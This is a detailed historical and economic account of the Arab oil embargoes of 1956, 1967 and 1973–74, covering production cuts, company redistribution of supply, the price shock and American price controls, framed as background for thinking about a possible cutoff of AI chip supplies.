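# The 1973 Arab oil embargo and what it suggests about withstanding a cutoff of AI supplies

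## Oil dependence and the failed embargoes of 1956 and 1967

In the 1973 oil embargo, Arab producers withheld oil to try to change Western policy towards Israel. The embargo began that October, during Egypt and Syria's war with Israel, and officially ended in March 1974. The producers cut their output and refused to sell to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries, and within three months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Inflation and recession followed in much of the industrial world, and importing governments spent the next decade building defences against a repeat.

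The supplies that artificial intelligence (AI) depends on, above all specialised chips, now face a similar danger. A few states control essential stages of the supply chain, and if one of them were sanctioned for breaking an international agreement on AI, it could retaliate by cutting off its customers.

Arab governments had already tried to use oil as a weapon in 1956 and 1967, with little result.

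### Terms and parties

An embargo is a refusal to sell to named countries, while a production cut reduces total output. If a producer refuses to sell to Britain but pumps as much as before, its oil goes to other buyers, and Britain can buy the oil they would have taken from elsewhere. A production cut leaves less oil for all buyers, whether or not they are embargoed. Output is usually measured in millions of barrels a day (mb/d). Spare capacity is the extra output a producer can bring on from existing wells within weeks or a few months.

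Until the early 1970s a small group of Western companies, the largest of them nicknamed the "Seven Sisters", ran most of the international oil trade. They held concessions from the producing states and pumped, shipped, refined and sold the oil. They paid the host governments taxes and royalties, which they calculated from an official price per barrel called the posted price. In 1960 Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) to defend that income. Three Arab producers set up a separate body, the Organization of Arab Petroleum Exporting Countries (OAPEC), in 1968, after the second failed embargo.

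### The Suez disruption of 1956

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, and Britain, France and Israel attacked it that autumn. The canal closed from November until March 1957. Saboteurs in Syria blew up a pumping station on the pipeline that carried Iraqi oil to the Mediterranean, which shut the line for nine months. Saudi Arabia embargoed Britain and France but did not cut production. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *The oil weapon* (2005), the two blockages reduced output by 2 million barrels a day, which was less than the world's spare capacity, and the Saudi embargo was largely symbolic.

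The difficulty was moving the oil. A minister told Parliament that about two-thirds of Britain's imports in 1955 had come directly through the canal or the Iraqi pipelines (Hansard, 1956). In *Middle East crises and world petroleum movements* (1958), Harold Lubell of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, treated the episode as a shipping crisis that the Western companies met by reorganising their tanker fleets. They needed protection from American antitrust law to do this together, and the American government provided it by authorising a Middle East Emergency Committee of oil companies.

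Europe still ran short of oil for months. In December 1956 the industry newsletter PIRINC (1956) forecast a 15–20% fall in European consumption. British ministers estimated that supplies were about 75% of normal after the first reorganisation and expected 80% for the first quarter of 1957 (Hansard, 1957).

American wells could have closed more of that gap sooner. The Texas Railroad Commission, a state regulator that controlled 45% of US output, limited how many days a month wells could run, which left a large reserve of idle capacity. The commission was slow to release it. Time's *How to Get Bad Publicity* reported that independent producers feared being left with excess output once Europe's emergency had passed. The commission waited until 19 February 1957 to raise the March allowance to 18 days, which added just over 200,000 barrels a day.

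### The embargo of June 1967

Two weeks before the Six-Day War of June 1967, US officials worked out what they could do if Arab oil stopped. In a memorandum now among the declassified papers in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, they put Arab production at 9.6 million barrels a day, including 3.2 million from Saudi Arabia, 2.9 million from Kuwait and 1.7 million from Libya, and listed where replacement oil might come from.

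| Source of extra oil (mb/d) | At once | Within six months |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.0 | 2.5–3.0 |
| Iran | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 | 0.35–0.5 |
| Indonesia | 0.1 | 0.15–0.3 |
| Total | 1.6 | 3.8–4.6 |

Even after six months, these sources would have replaced less than half of all Arab output, and Europe would have paid about two-thirds more per barrel. The officials thought importers could tolerate losing two of the region's five major producers together with the Suez Canal. A complete and lasting Arab shutdown would have done serious damage in 1967 too, but it never happened.

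Arab oil ministers met in Baghdad on 4 and 5 June 1967 and resolved to deny oil to any country that took part in aggression against an Arab state. On 6 June, the second day of the war, Radio Cairo claimed that American aircraft had joined the Israeli attacks. Iraq stopped oil shipments to the United States and Britain the same day. Kuwait, Algeria and Bahrain followed, and several producers also embargoed West Germany.

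Some of these governments had little desire for the embargo to succeed. The emir of Kuwait told the US embassy that by stopping shipments promptly he had shown his Arab loyalty and averted sabotage of the oilfields. Two days later he proposed falsifying cargo documents so that tankers could keep supplying Britain and the United States. The British Foreign Office advised against it, as a matter "of prudence rather than ethics". Libya at first went further than the Baghdad resolution and banned all production and exports, which surprised its own petroleum minister. Later papers in the State Department volume show that by August it was selling to West Germany on condition that nobody publicised the shipments, and encouraging indirect deliveries to the embargoed countries through Canada and Ireland. Abu Dhabi was exporting to Britain. Officials in Bonn let importers declare their oil as "Arab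 State" oil and asked no more questions.

The non-Arab members of OPEC refused to help. Venezuela told the Arab states that it would not embargo the United States, and an Iranian diplomat remarked with satisfaction on how much more oil his country had sold since June.

Brookings' *The 1967 War and the “oil weapon”* reports that at most 1.5 million barrels a day left the market between June and August. The United States raised its own output by about 1 million barrels a day, and Iran and Venezuela supplied the rest. Shipping was again the tighter constraint, because the war had closed the Suez Canal. In a briefing on 29 June, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of a Briefing by Director of Central Intelligence McCone* (1967), former CIA director John McCone said that a tanker needed 68 days for the round trip from the Persian Gulf to Europe around Africa, compared with 22 to 24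 through Suez, and that European stocks had fallen from 60–70 days of supply to 30–40. He also complained that Texas and Louisiana were again slow to raise production. But the oil companies rearranged their cargoes, new supertankers eased the shortage of ships, and by early August British and German officials regarded the situation as manageable.

An Arab summit at Khartoum ended the embargo on 1 September 1967. In return for being able to sell oil again, the three conservative producers promised annual payments to Egypt and Jordan, with Kuwait giving $154 million, Saudi Arabia $140 million and Libya $84 million. In January 1968 the same three founded the Organization of Arab Petroleum Exporting Countries (OAPEC). Its charter admitted only states whose main income came from oil, which excluded Egypt and, as the Saudi minister interpreted it, Algeria. American diplomats saw OAPEC as an attempt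 by moderate producers to keep control of oil policy.

### What had changed by 1973

American oil output peaked in 1970 at just over 9 mb/d, when demand was approaching 15 mb/d, according to *The Arab Oil Embargo*, a retrospective from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Growing consumption had absorbed the idle capacity that Europe had relied on in both earlier crises. In 1967, officials had counted on an extra 1 mb/d from North America at once and up to 3 mb/d within six months. The White House's *Oil Contingency Paper* (1973), written on 7 October, the day after the new war began, estimated that the United States could raise its output by 350,000 barrels a day in 60 to 90 days.

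Imports filled the gap, and by August 1973 they met almost a third of American consumption. Officials thought the share might reach 60% by 1985. Federal price controls made matters worse by holding down what American producers earned and encouraging people to use more oil. Parts of the country ran short of fuel before any Arab government had acted.

Most of the remaining spare capacity was in Saudi Arabia, which made it the producer of last resort, the only country that could make up a large loss elsewhere if it chose to. American planners were relying on it to quadruple its output by 1985.

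The companies' position had also weakened. Under the Tehran and Tripoli agreements of 1971, they had to negotiate posted prices with governments, and the producing states were taking shares in the concessions or nationalising them.

### What officials expected

Western governments foresaw an embargo. In March 1973 President Nixon ordered a study of energy and national security, and in July the National Petroleum Council, an industry body that advises the US government, delivered an interim report on *Emergency Preparedness for Interruption of Petroleum Imports into the United States* (1973). *Memorandum From Philip A. Odeen of the National Security Council Staff* summarised the presidential study for Henry Kissinger in mid-August. The drafters thought an Arab boycott would probably single out the United States. They considered the armed forces safe, because military needs came to only a tenth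 of domestic production, and saw economic disruption as the real danger. Kissinger wrote "What is it?" in the margin beside the memorandum's sentence on that danger.

On 7 October, White House staff assessed the danger of losing Arab oil, which made up 10% of American consumption, 75% of Europe's and 50% of Japan's. The United States had 420 million barrels of usable stocks, enough to replace Arab supplies for more than 200 days. But the staff expected serious regional shortages almost immediately, because the stocks were not where the imports arrived. The Treasury believed the president would have to ration fuel or at least allocate it by order.

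Much of this planning concerned the wrong threat. On 14 October an interagency group sent Kissinger a paper under a covering note by Soessel (1973), *Actions in the Event of an Arab Oil Embargo*. The paper dealt with a total embargo and expressly left aside lesser steps such as a reduction in output. Three days later Arab ministers chose to cut output. American officials had given some thought to that possibility. Odeen described a separate analysis of a Saudi decision to limit production, which the drafters thought rationing and conservation could largely offset by lowering demand as much as 10%. But they were thinking mainly of a producer with more money than it could spend, and had not connected that case to war.

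European planners made a similar mistake. The historian Nuno Luis Madureira examined their files for the collection by Bösch and Graf (2014), *The Energy Crises of the 1970s*. British officials argued in 1971 that large reserve stocks would deter an embargo, because most OPEC countries needed their revenue and would lose heavily while importers drew on their stocks. Experts expected oil to cost between $3 and $4.50 a barrel in 1985. Madureira credits three men with guessing what was coming, including James Akins, the State Department official who had drafted the replacement estimates of May 1967.

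Nearly everyone missed the preparations for war. On 23 August 1973 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, reportedly made an unannounced visit to King Faisal of Saudi Arabia in Riyadh, where the two agreed to use oil in support of an attack on Israel. Only days earlier, Odeen had told Kissinger that the study's single page on the Arab–Israeli dispute was inadequate. The agreement between Sadat and Faisal was loose. The Saudis helped pay for Egypt's war effort and knew when the attack would come, but Madureira found that Sadat was unsure whether Faisal would keep his promise, and Faisal acted only after Washington had sided with Israel. Plans for using oil were further along than the commitment to use it. Egypt's petroleum ministry had commissioned a study of how to use oil politically, and by one account the Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, had the study before the war.

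### Three conditions for a usable oil weapon

Intent alone would have achieved little, as 1967 had shown. Three conditions made the weapon usable in 1973.

There was no spare capacity outside the group. Madureira reports that many economists regard this as the real cause of the price shock and argue that the Arab states would have failed again in a slack market. The argument is strong for an embargo but weaker for a production cut, because a deep enough cut does some harm in any market. According to the estimates of May 1967, a full Arab shutdown would have exceeded that year's spare capacity too. Because the market was tight in 1973, a fairly small cut was enough.

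Importers also had no quick substitute for oil. Europe had run mainly on coal until the 1950s and had since rebuilt its economy around oil. The White House staff thought that American users could replace 250,000 barrels of oil a day with coal within three months, about 1.5% of national oil consumption. They hoped conservation would save ten times as much, but the measures they listed, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour and cooler houses, added up to only half of what they hoped. New domestic supplies would take even longer. Odeen reported that for about five years the country had essentially no alternative to importing more.

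The main producers could also afford to forgo revenue. In 1967 Libya was pressing within weeks to resume sales because it needed the money. By 1973 American officials expected Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi to earn a combined total of more than $20 billion a year by 1980, more than they could spend at home. For a government in that position, leaving oil in the ground was a way of saving. Not every Arab producer was so comfortable, but these three included Saudi Arabia, which had the most oil to withhold, and the British plan to deter an embargo by threatening the sellers' income would not have worked on them.

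## The embargo and production cuts, October 1973 to March 1974

In the second half of October 1973, oil producers took three separate measures. The Gulf members of OPEC raised the price of oil, most Arab producers cut their output, and Arab governments stopped selling to certain countries. OPEC itself never embargoed anyone, although people often call all three measures "the OPEC embargo". Licklider (1988), in *The Power of Oil*, points out that only Arab states withheld oil, and did so for a political purpose, while all the exporters were concerned with the price.

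| Measure | Who used it | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Price rise | Six Gulf members of OPEC, including Iran | All buyers |
| Production cut | Most OAPEC members, but not Iraq | All buyers, though the producers promised to spare their friends |
| Embargo | Arab producers, including Iraq | The United States, the Netherlands and a few others |

Iran raised its price but kept selling to everyone. JTA's *Arab Oil War to Continue*, a news agency report from October 1973, says Iran decided to keep exporting at its existing level. Iraq embargoed the United States and the Netherlands but refused to cut production.

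### The price rise, the first cut and the embargo

In October 1973 the Gulf producers opened talks with the oil companies by demanding a posted price of $6.02 a barrel, twice the existing $3.01. The governments ended the negotiation while the companies were still working on a counteroffer. On 16 October the governments announced a posted price of $5.12, an increase of 70%, and from that day they set posted prices without the companies' agreement.

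The market price rose by much less than the posted price, the figure on which the companies paid tax. According to the CIA's *International Oil Developments* (1973), a regular intelligence report on the oil trade, the governments also set future posted prices at 140% of the market price, which implied a market price of about $3.65. Saudi oil had sold for $2.80 on 1 October, so the increase was about 30%. A further increase at the end of December took the posted price to nearly $12.

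Arab oil ministers met in Kuwait on 17 October and agreed to cut production by 5% a month. In their communiqué, reprinted in *The Question of Energy and Raw Materials* (1980), they said that Arab countries had been pumping more oil than their own economies needed, for the sake of consumers. They complained that the industrial countries had meanwhile done nothing about Israel's occupation of Arab land since 1967, and they singled out the United States for supporting Israel before and during the war. The cuts were to continue until Israel had left all the occupied territories and the Palestinians had regained their legal rights. *Time* observed that the ministers had deliberately kept the political conditions for restoring output vague.

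The embargo came a few days later, and governments imposed it one at a time. The ministers in Kuwait had only recommended an embargo on Israel's allies, according to the Center for Israel Education, an American teaching organisation. On 19 October President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in emergency aid to Israel, and Libya announced an embargo on the United States the same day. ADST, an association that collects American diplomats' recollections, dates the embargoes by Saudi Arabia and the other Arab producers to 20 October. The Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* therefore misdates the embargo to 17 October, and one of its captions wrongly attributes it to OPEC.

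Licklider reports that Nixon and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, argued for a large aid request partly because they thought Arab governments were already so angry that an aid bill would make no difference. But the large request seems to have finally prompted the Saudis to impose an embargo. Kissinger learned of their decision on a flight to Moscow, where he was going to arrange a ceasefire.

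Besides the United States, the embargo covered the Netherlands, Portugal, South Africa and Rhodesia. On 9 October the Dutch government had condemned the Egyptian and Syrian attack, and its ministers had appeared at rallies for Israel, but the embargo surprised the government. At first Dutch officials could not find out whether their country was on the list.

### The November cut

Some producers cut more than others. Saudi Arabia reduced its output by 10% in mid-October, twice what the Kuwait agreement required, and then stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands. Libya and Algeria applied the cuts loosely. A second 5% reduction began on 31 October, according to Dawn's *Arab oil exports* (2023), a reprint from the Pakistani newspaper's 1973 pages.

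On 4 November the ministers replaced these steps with a single requirement that each country cut its output to 25% below the September level. The CIA (1973) explained in a brief the next day that Saudi Arabia had already cut that much, counting its embargoed shipments, so the decision committed the other producers to match King Faisal's cut. The agency expected the decision to deepen the total Arab reduction by about five percentage points.

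The 25% production cut already included the embargoed oil, so adding the embargo on top of it counts the same barrels twice. Saudi Arabia produced 8.5 mb/d in September and cut 10% of that, or about 0.85 mb/d. It also stopped supplying the United States and the Netherlands with roughly 1.35 mb/d, including oil that had reached them through refineries in other countries, and left that oil in the ground instead of selling it to other customers. Together these reductions came to 2.2 mb/d, or about 26% of September output.

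The Arab states cut oil production by about 25%, to roughly three-quarters of its former level. Some accounts misstate this as a cut to 25% of that level.

Another 5% cut was due in December. Reuters reported at the time that on 18 November, after the European Community issued a statement on the Middle East that leaned towards the Arab position, the ministers exempted all its members except the Netherlands from that cut. They later exempted Japan and the Philippines too. With so many exemptions there was little left to cut, and the CIA assumed that production stayed level from November to December.

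### Relaxation in December and the end of the embargo

Arab heads of state met in Algiers in the last week of November. They published a declaration and adopted secret resolutions, which a Lebanese newspaper printed on 4 December. Its editor was arrested, according to the note accompanying the Arab League's *Declaration of the Arab Summit Conference at Algiers* (1973). Licklider regards this meeting as the high point of Arab militancy. By early December, he writes, the oil ministers were ready to accept a US-guaranteed timetable for Israeli withdrawal instead of the withdrawal itself.

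On 8 December the Arab oil ministers decided to resume the monthly 5% cuts in January, which surprised most observers. Less than three weeks later they changed their minds. The 21 December issue of the CIA's *International Oil Developments* (1973) gives a likely reason. Saudi officials had begun to say that continued use of the oil weapon might cause a world depression, which would hurt the Arab countries too. They also saw that the cuts might be strengthening the American economy relative to those of Europe and Japan.

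In a communiqué of 25 December, OAPEC (1973) said it had aimed to draw attention to the Arab cause without bringing about an economic collapse. The ministers cancelled the January cut and raised output by 10% of the September level, so that production would be 15% below September instead of 25%. They exempted Japan from the cuts and let Belgium receive its oil through Dutch ports, provided it could guarantee that none stayed in the Netherlands. They kept the embargo on the United States and the Netherlands.

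Kissinger negotiated an agreement to separate the Egyptian and Israeli armies, which the two countries signed on 18 January 1974. The prospect of a settlement between Israel and Syria was then enough to end the embargo, according to the State Department account reprinted by the Jewish Virtual Library as *The United States and the Oil Embargo*. On 18 March, in Vienna, seven states lifted the embargo on the United States: Algeria, Bahrain, Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Dawn reported that Libya and Syria dissented, that Iraq did not attend, and that the Algerian chairman stressed that the decision was provisional. Israel had still not withdrawn from the occupied territories, as the Arab states had demanded in October.

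### How much oil the market lost

In December 1973 the CIA compared that month's estimated output with September's.

| Producers (mb/d) | September 1973 | December 1973 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 8.53 | 6.40 | −25% |
| Kuwait | 3.48 | 2.61 | −25% |
| Libya | 2.29 | 1.71 | −25% |
| Other Arab producers | 6.25 | 5.27 | −16% |
| All Arab producers | 20.55 | 15.99 | −22% |
| Iran, Nigeria and Indonesia | 9.25 | 9.65 | +4% |
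| All other producers | 27.69 | 28.05 | +1% |
| World | 57.48 | 53.69 | −6.6% |

Arab producers cut output by about 4.6 million barrels a day, or 22%. Other producers pumped nearly 0.8 million more, which left a net world loss of 3.8 million barrels a day, or 6.6%. They could add little more in the time they had. Venezuela was already close to capacity, and the United States added only about 50,000 barrels a day.

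The loss was larger relative to the oil that importers could buy. The communist countries produced nearly all the oil they used and traded little with the rest of the world. Output in the rest of the world fell by about 8%. The net loss equaled 11% of the roughly 34 mb/d traded internationally before the crisis.

Consumption had also been growing. Arab producers had planned to pump 21.6 million barrels per day (mb/d) in December, more than in September. They fell short of that plan by 5.9 mb/d, or 27%, and Saudi Arabia accounted for 3 mb/d of the shortfall.

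For all these numbers, the CIA assumed that the six states that had signed up to the November cut would make it in full. It took their September output and subtracted a quarter, although it had just reported that Libya and Algeria were enforcing the earlier cuts loosely. If some of the six cut less than they had agreed to, the real loss was smaller.

Iraq openly stayed out of the production cuts. Its output dipped to 1.8 million barrels a day in October only because the war had damaged the Syrian terminal from which it exported, and output had almost recovered by December. Its embargo on the United States and the Netherlands affected 50,000 barrels a day, or 3% of its exports. The CIA thought Iraq was much less able to afford cuts than most Arab producers, because its revenue had suffered after it nationalised its main oil company in 1972 and it needed money for development. The Iraqi government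 also believed that cutting supplies would make more enemies than friends for the Arab cause.

### Friendly, neutral and hostile importers

The producers sorted their customers by policy towards Israel. In the December communiqué, the ministers divided countries into those that supported the Arabs, those that supported the enemy, and neutrals. Hostile countries were to receive no Arab oil, while friendly countries were to receive their normal supplies, generally based on their imports earlier in 1973. The neutrals shared what remained.

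Any further cut therefore fell entirely on the neutral countries. If they took about 60% of Arab exports, a 5% cut in the total would reduce their supplies by about 8%. The CIA estimated that they would have lost this much in January if the ministers had gone ahead with the cut. Neutral governments had a strong reason to seek promotion to the friendly list, and each promotion made things worse for the remaining neutrals.

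France and Britain were on the friendly list, though some accounts wrongly name Britain among the embargoed countries. Most of the rest of Western Europe was in the neutral group. Japan had thought of itself as uninvolved, but Saudi Arabia and Kuwait declared it "nonfriendly" on 7 November. It did not become formally friendly until 25 December, after its government had issued statements more favourable to the Arab side. Canada's government spent at least a month trying to learn whether the country was under embargo. Licklider concludes that it was, and that the producers moved it to the neutral group in December.

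Individual producers also kept their own lists. Abu Dhabi classed Japan and West Germany as friendly before other producers did, and Saudi Arabia added Taiwan. This is one reason published lists of embargoed and favoured countries disagree.

### How the companies spread the loss

The Arab producers could decide only where their own oil went. The large Western companies still bought and shipped most of the oil in international trade, from both Arab and non-Arab countries, and they could redirect non-Arab cargoes without breaking any Arab rule.

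Suppose a company had been sending Saudi oil to Rotterdam and Iranian oil to Japan. After the embargo, it could send the Iranian oil to Rotterdam and offer its Japanese customers some of the Saudi oil still on sale. Dutch refineries would keep running, and the company would obey the embargo because no Arab oil would reach the Netherlands. But because total output had fallen, the company would have less oil to send to Japan than it had diverted, so part of the Dutch loss would shift to Japan.

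The CIA found companies doing this on a large scale by mid-December. The largest shift it could identify was Iranian and Indonesian oil going to Rotterdam, mostly diverted from Japan. Under the Arab rules, Rotterdam should have lost 2.3 million barrels a day of its usual 3.2 million, but it had probably lost between 1.0 and 1.3 million. Dutch refineries processed about a fifth less oil in December than in September, but they were still handling 1.1 million barrels a day, more than the roughly 0.8 million the Dutch themselves had used before the crisis.

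Spare tankers made this easier. Importers had been short of ships in 1956 and 1967, and in mid-October 1973 carrying oil from the Gulf to Western Europe still cost a record $45 a ton. Because there was less oil to carry, the rate had dropped to $4.74 a ton for one large cargo by 11 December.

The companies seem to have shared oil mainly to keep their own refineries supplied. Governments had not organised the sharing. The other members of the European Community refused to pool oil with the Dutch, and Britain opposed the companies' efforts to send non-Arab oil to embargoed countries. Most West European governments nevertheless tolerated what the CIA called an "under-the-table" system. The Netherlands' partners softened their attitude towards the end of November, partly because the Dutch government had threatened to stop exporting natural gas to them.

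Arab governments tried to stop oil from reaching embargoed countries indirectly. Saudi Arabia offered to let oil for other European countries pass through Rotterdam if Arab inspectors could watch the port, but the Dutch refused. In December the ministers promised extra oil to certain friendly countries on condition that they did not pass it on or use it to replace oil from non-Arab sources. The second condition was probably meant to stop oil companies from sending the replaced non-Arab oil to embargoed countries.

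### Who lost oil

The CIA estimated how the shortage would be distributed in the first quarter of 1974 and compared its estimate with two other cases. In one, everybody followed the Arab rules and non-Arab oil went to its usual customers. In the other, all importers except the United States lost the same percentage of their imports.

| Loss as % of expected consumption | Arab rules, no diversion | Equal sharing outside the US | CIA estimate |
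|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Western Europe | 18 | 13 | 13 |
| Japan | 6 | 14 | 19 |
| Other importers | 6 | 9 | 7 |

The companies moved oil towards Europe, reducing Europe's loss to what it would have been under equal sharing. Japan, which would have done comparatively well under the Arab rules, fared worst. The Emergency Petroleum Supply Committee's own estimates put the loss at 16% for Europe and 14% for Japan, but participants at its 11 December meeting generally agreed that more oil was leaving Asia than their report indicated.

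The American figure is weaker evidence because the CIA made no allowance for non-Arab oil that companies might divert to American ports. It assumed that the United States would lose all the Arab oil it had been receiving directly and indirectly, about 2 mb/d, plus the 0.5 mb/d by which those imports had been expected to grow. The agency reported signs of such diversion in the Caribbean, where refineries sent about 80% of their exports to the United States. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had embargoed the region's main refineries to stop their oil from reaching the United States that way. Yet by 11 December the refineries in Trinidad had reduced their processing by only 65,000 barrels a day, rather than the expected 210,000. They were probably using up stocks, and companies may have been sending them Venezuelan oil.

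Within Europe, a country's place on the Arab lists was a poor predictor of how much oil it would lose. The CIA made the following projections for January 1974.

| Country | Status under the Arab rules | Drop from September supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Neutral | 25–30% |
| West Germany | Neutral | 20–25% |
| Netherlands | Embargoed | 15–20% |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | Neutral | 12–17% |
| Britain | Friendly | 8–10% |
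| Portugal | Embargoed | 4–6% |
| Italy | Neutral | 2–4% |
| France | Friendly | 2–3% |

These were forecasts, made four days before the ministers relaxed the cuts. Tankers took about a month to reach Europe around Africa, so much of the oil due in January had already left the Gulf. The CIA also projected losses of 30–40% for Denmark, Ireland and Switzerland by April, but it assumed further monthly cuts that OAPEC then cancelled.

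Refining explains much of the pattern. Denmark and West Germany imported a large share of their oil as finished products such as petrol and heating oil, and refining countries were keeping more of these for themselves. Italy banned all oil exports, even to its partners in the European Community. The Netherlands could protect its own consumers by exporting less, which hurt the countries it normally supplied. West Germany received 36% of its oil through Rotterdam, and Belgium and Luxembourg 62%.

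Britain lost oil in the same way. It imported 17% of its oil as refined products, many of them from Rotterdam, and the embargo on the Dutch port caused about half of Britain's shortfall. The rest arose because companies diverted cargoes and other countries restricted their exports. Portugal, which was under embargo, replaced its Arab crude with West African oil and stood to lose less than Britain.

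## How a small loss of supply quadrupled the price

Between early October 1973 and 1 January 1974, the posted price of Saudi light crude rose from $3.01 to $11.65 a barrel, while world oil output fell by about 7%. Oil users cut back so little in the short run when the price rises that a loss of this size can raise the price a lot, but fear, a weak dollar and the producers' new control over prices also contributed.

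### What the price rise implies about demand

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price changes by 1%. Short-run elasticity covers the first weeks or months, when people still have the same cars, boilers and factories. A commuter can drive more slowly or share a lift, but replacing the car takes longer. Before the crisis, income seems to have affected American oil consumption much more than price did. Hamilton (2009) found that consumption rose by about 1% for every 1% rise in national income until 1973, despite large postwar changes in the relative price of oil.

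Suppose that the lost supply was the only reason for the price rise. The increase from $3.01 to $11.65 was then just enough to make buyers use 7% less. The calculation uses natural logarithms (ln), because for changes this large an ordinary percentage depends on which price one starts from:

elasticity = ln(0.93) ÷ ln(11.65 ÷ 3.01) = −0.073 ÷ 1.353 = −0.054

Without the minus sign, that is about 0.05. At this elasticity, a 10% rise in price reduces consumption by half of one per cent.

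Both the price rise and the size of the supply loss are uncertain. If posted prices were still 140% of market prices in January, the market price was about $8.30, three times the $2.80 of 1 October. The size of the loss depends on the months and countries included. *Historical Oil Shocks* (Hamilton, 2010) gives an average world shortfall of 2.3 million barrels a day over the six months after September, about 4% of output. But output outside the communist countries fell by about 8% at the worst point.

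| Loss of supply | Elasticity from posted prices | Elasticity from implied market prices |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 7% | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 8% | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Because demand responded so little to price, withholding oil was profitable. A producer that cut its exports by a quarter and sold the rest at three times the old price would earn more than twice as much as before, and it would still have the unsold oil in the ground.

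By the same calculation, a 7% loss would have raised the posted price only to about $6.20 if the true elasticity was 0.1, and to about $4.30 if it was 0.2. Other causes would then have to explain the rest of the rise. Hamilton cites several surveys of the evidence that put the short-run elasticity of oil demand very low, but he also lists studies by Lutz Kilian and others that found higher values.

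The timing suggests that causes other than the lost supply mattered. The largest price increase took effect on 1 January, a week after the Arab ministers decided to relax their cuts. If the price had depended only on the supply of oil, it should have begun to fall.

### Hoarding, auctions and the dollar

Buyers who feared a worse shortage tried to stockpile oil, which deepened the shortage. If importers try to add ten days' supply to their stocks over a hundred days, their purchases rise by 10%, which is more than the production cuts took away. *Energy Considerations in United States Foreign Policy* (Houthakker 1981) attributes the sharp rise in spot prices (prices for single cargoes sold outside long-term contracts) in late 1973 to this kind of panic buying.

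Nobody measured this hoarding well. The energy economist Joel Darmstadter, writing later in the magazine *Resources*, thinks companies probably built up their stocks aggressively as the political situation worsened, but says this is hard to document. The energy consultant Sara Vakshouri said at a conference that the panic had been out of proportion to the cut, partly because buyers had poor information about how much oil was available (summarised in Coates Ulrichsen, Finley and colleagues, 2024, *Chaos in Energy Markets Then and Now*).

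Motorists hoarded too. In December 1973 an attendant in Connecticut told the *New York Times* that drivers would join the queue whenever they saw anyone filling up. They moved petrol from the station's tank to their own, so the station ran dry sooner.

Auctions showed how much frightened buyers would pay. Most crude still moved under contracts with the large Western companies, but producing governments now had some oil of their own to sell. In December Iran's national oil company invited bids and received offers of about $17 a barrel, more than three times the October posted price. The quantities were small and the bidders were the buyers most anxious for oil, so the bids were a poor guide to what the whole market would pay. But they gave the Gulf governments grounds for a large increase in the posted price, which they could now set without the companies' consent.

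Oil had also become cheap compared with other goods. In August 1971 President Nixon ended foreign central banks' right to exchange dollars for gold, and the dollar lost value. Oil was priced in dollars, and the Tehran and Tripoli agreements were meant to hold its price steady for several years. According to Hamilton, oil prices lagged behind American wholesale prices in the two years after Nixon's decision.

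| Commodity | Change in US producer prices, August 1971 to August 1973 |
|---|---|
| Food and animal feed | +96% |
| Lumber | +42% |
| Non-ferrous metals | +19% |
| Crude oil | +10% |
| Iron and steel | +8% |

The price of oil would therefore probably have risen even without a war. But the dollar fell over two years, which cannot account for oil prices nearly quadrupling in three months. Its decline helps explain why the exporters wanted to abandon the old agreements, and they could do so because the market was tight.

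### Why the cuts did more harm than the embargo

Morris Adelman, an oil economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the production cuts, rather than the embargo, did nearly all the damage. Buyers could get round the embargo by trading cargoes, but the fall in total output raised the price for everyone, including countries the producers considered friendly.

The distribution of the losses supports Adelman's argument, since the embargoed Netherlands stood to lose less oil than neutral West Germany. Darmstadter likewise calls the embargo "largely symbolic" and says the real harm came from the price rise.

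Darmstadter exaggerates, however, when he says that OPEC kept its output essentially unchanged during and after the war. In the monthly figures Hamilton uses, Arab output was 4.4 mb/d lower in November than in September, and other producers made up only a small part of the drop. Kilian objects that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait were pumping unusually large amounts in September and would have produced somewhat less in any case. This reduces the estimated loss but does not eliminate it.

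The embargo may also have raised the price indirectly, by frightening buyers, although it kept little oil from its intended targets. Houthakker describes the panic buying as a response to the embargo, and countries that might be embargoed next had good reason to stock up.

### American price controls and petrol queues

American motorists waited in line for petrol largely because their own government held the price down. Nixon had imposed price controls in 1971 to fight inflation, and the controls on oil outlasted most of the others. By June 1973, four months before the embargo, a government survey had found more than 1,000 filling stations closed for lack of petrol.

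When supply falls and the price can rise freely, it rises until drivers want only as much petrol as there is. If the law caps the price below that level, drivers want more than the stations have, and those who arrive early get what there is. Drivers then give up time as well as money to get petrol. Economists H. E. Frech and William Lee estimated the value of the time American drivers spent waiting, and Hamilton reports their results as a percentage of the money price.

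| Extra cost of waiting | December 1973 | March 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Urban drivers | 12% | 50% |
| Rural drivers | 24% | 84% |

In March 1974 a city driver who spent $5 on petrol also lost $2.50 worth of time queuing for it. If the price had been higher instead, the extra money would have gone to the seller, or to the government as tax, but nobody gained from the time drivers spent queuing.

Allocation rules made the shortages more uneven. In November 1973, Congress passed an emergency law that required suppliers to divide fuel among customers according to their 1972 purchases. A station in a growing suburb was entitled to too little, and its supplier could not freely send it petrol from a place where demand had fallen.

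The controls also kept discouraging American production after the world price jumped. Between November 1973 and February 1974, the American producer price of crude rose by 51%, while the Gulf posted price more than doubled. Houthakker blames the low controlled price for weak conservation and poor domestic output, and notes that American oil imports more than doubled in the mid-1970s. European countries and Japan passed the higher price on to consumers and also raised fuel taxes. Coates Ulrichsen and colleagues report that the speakers on an energy markets panel agreed that price controls in the consuming countries had caused the shortages. The controls did cause the queues, because without them Americans would have paid more and waited less, but they did not cause the loss of oil.

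### Growth and inflation in the main importers

The American recession began in November 1973 and lasted until early 1975. Output shrank at 1.8% a year, after growing at 4.3% a year in the three years before, and inflation rose from 5.2% to 9.6% a year. Unemployment rose from 4.9% in 1973 to 8.5% in 1975. Economists call stagnant output with high inflation "stagflation".

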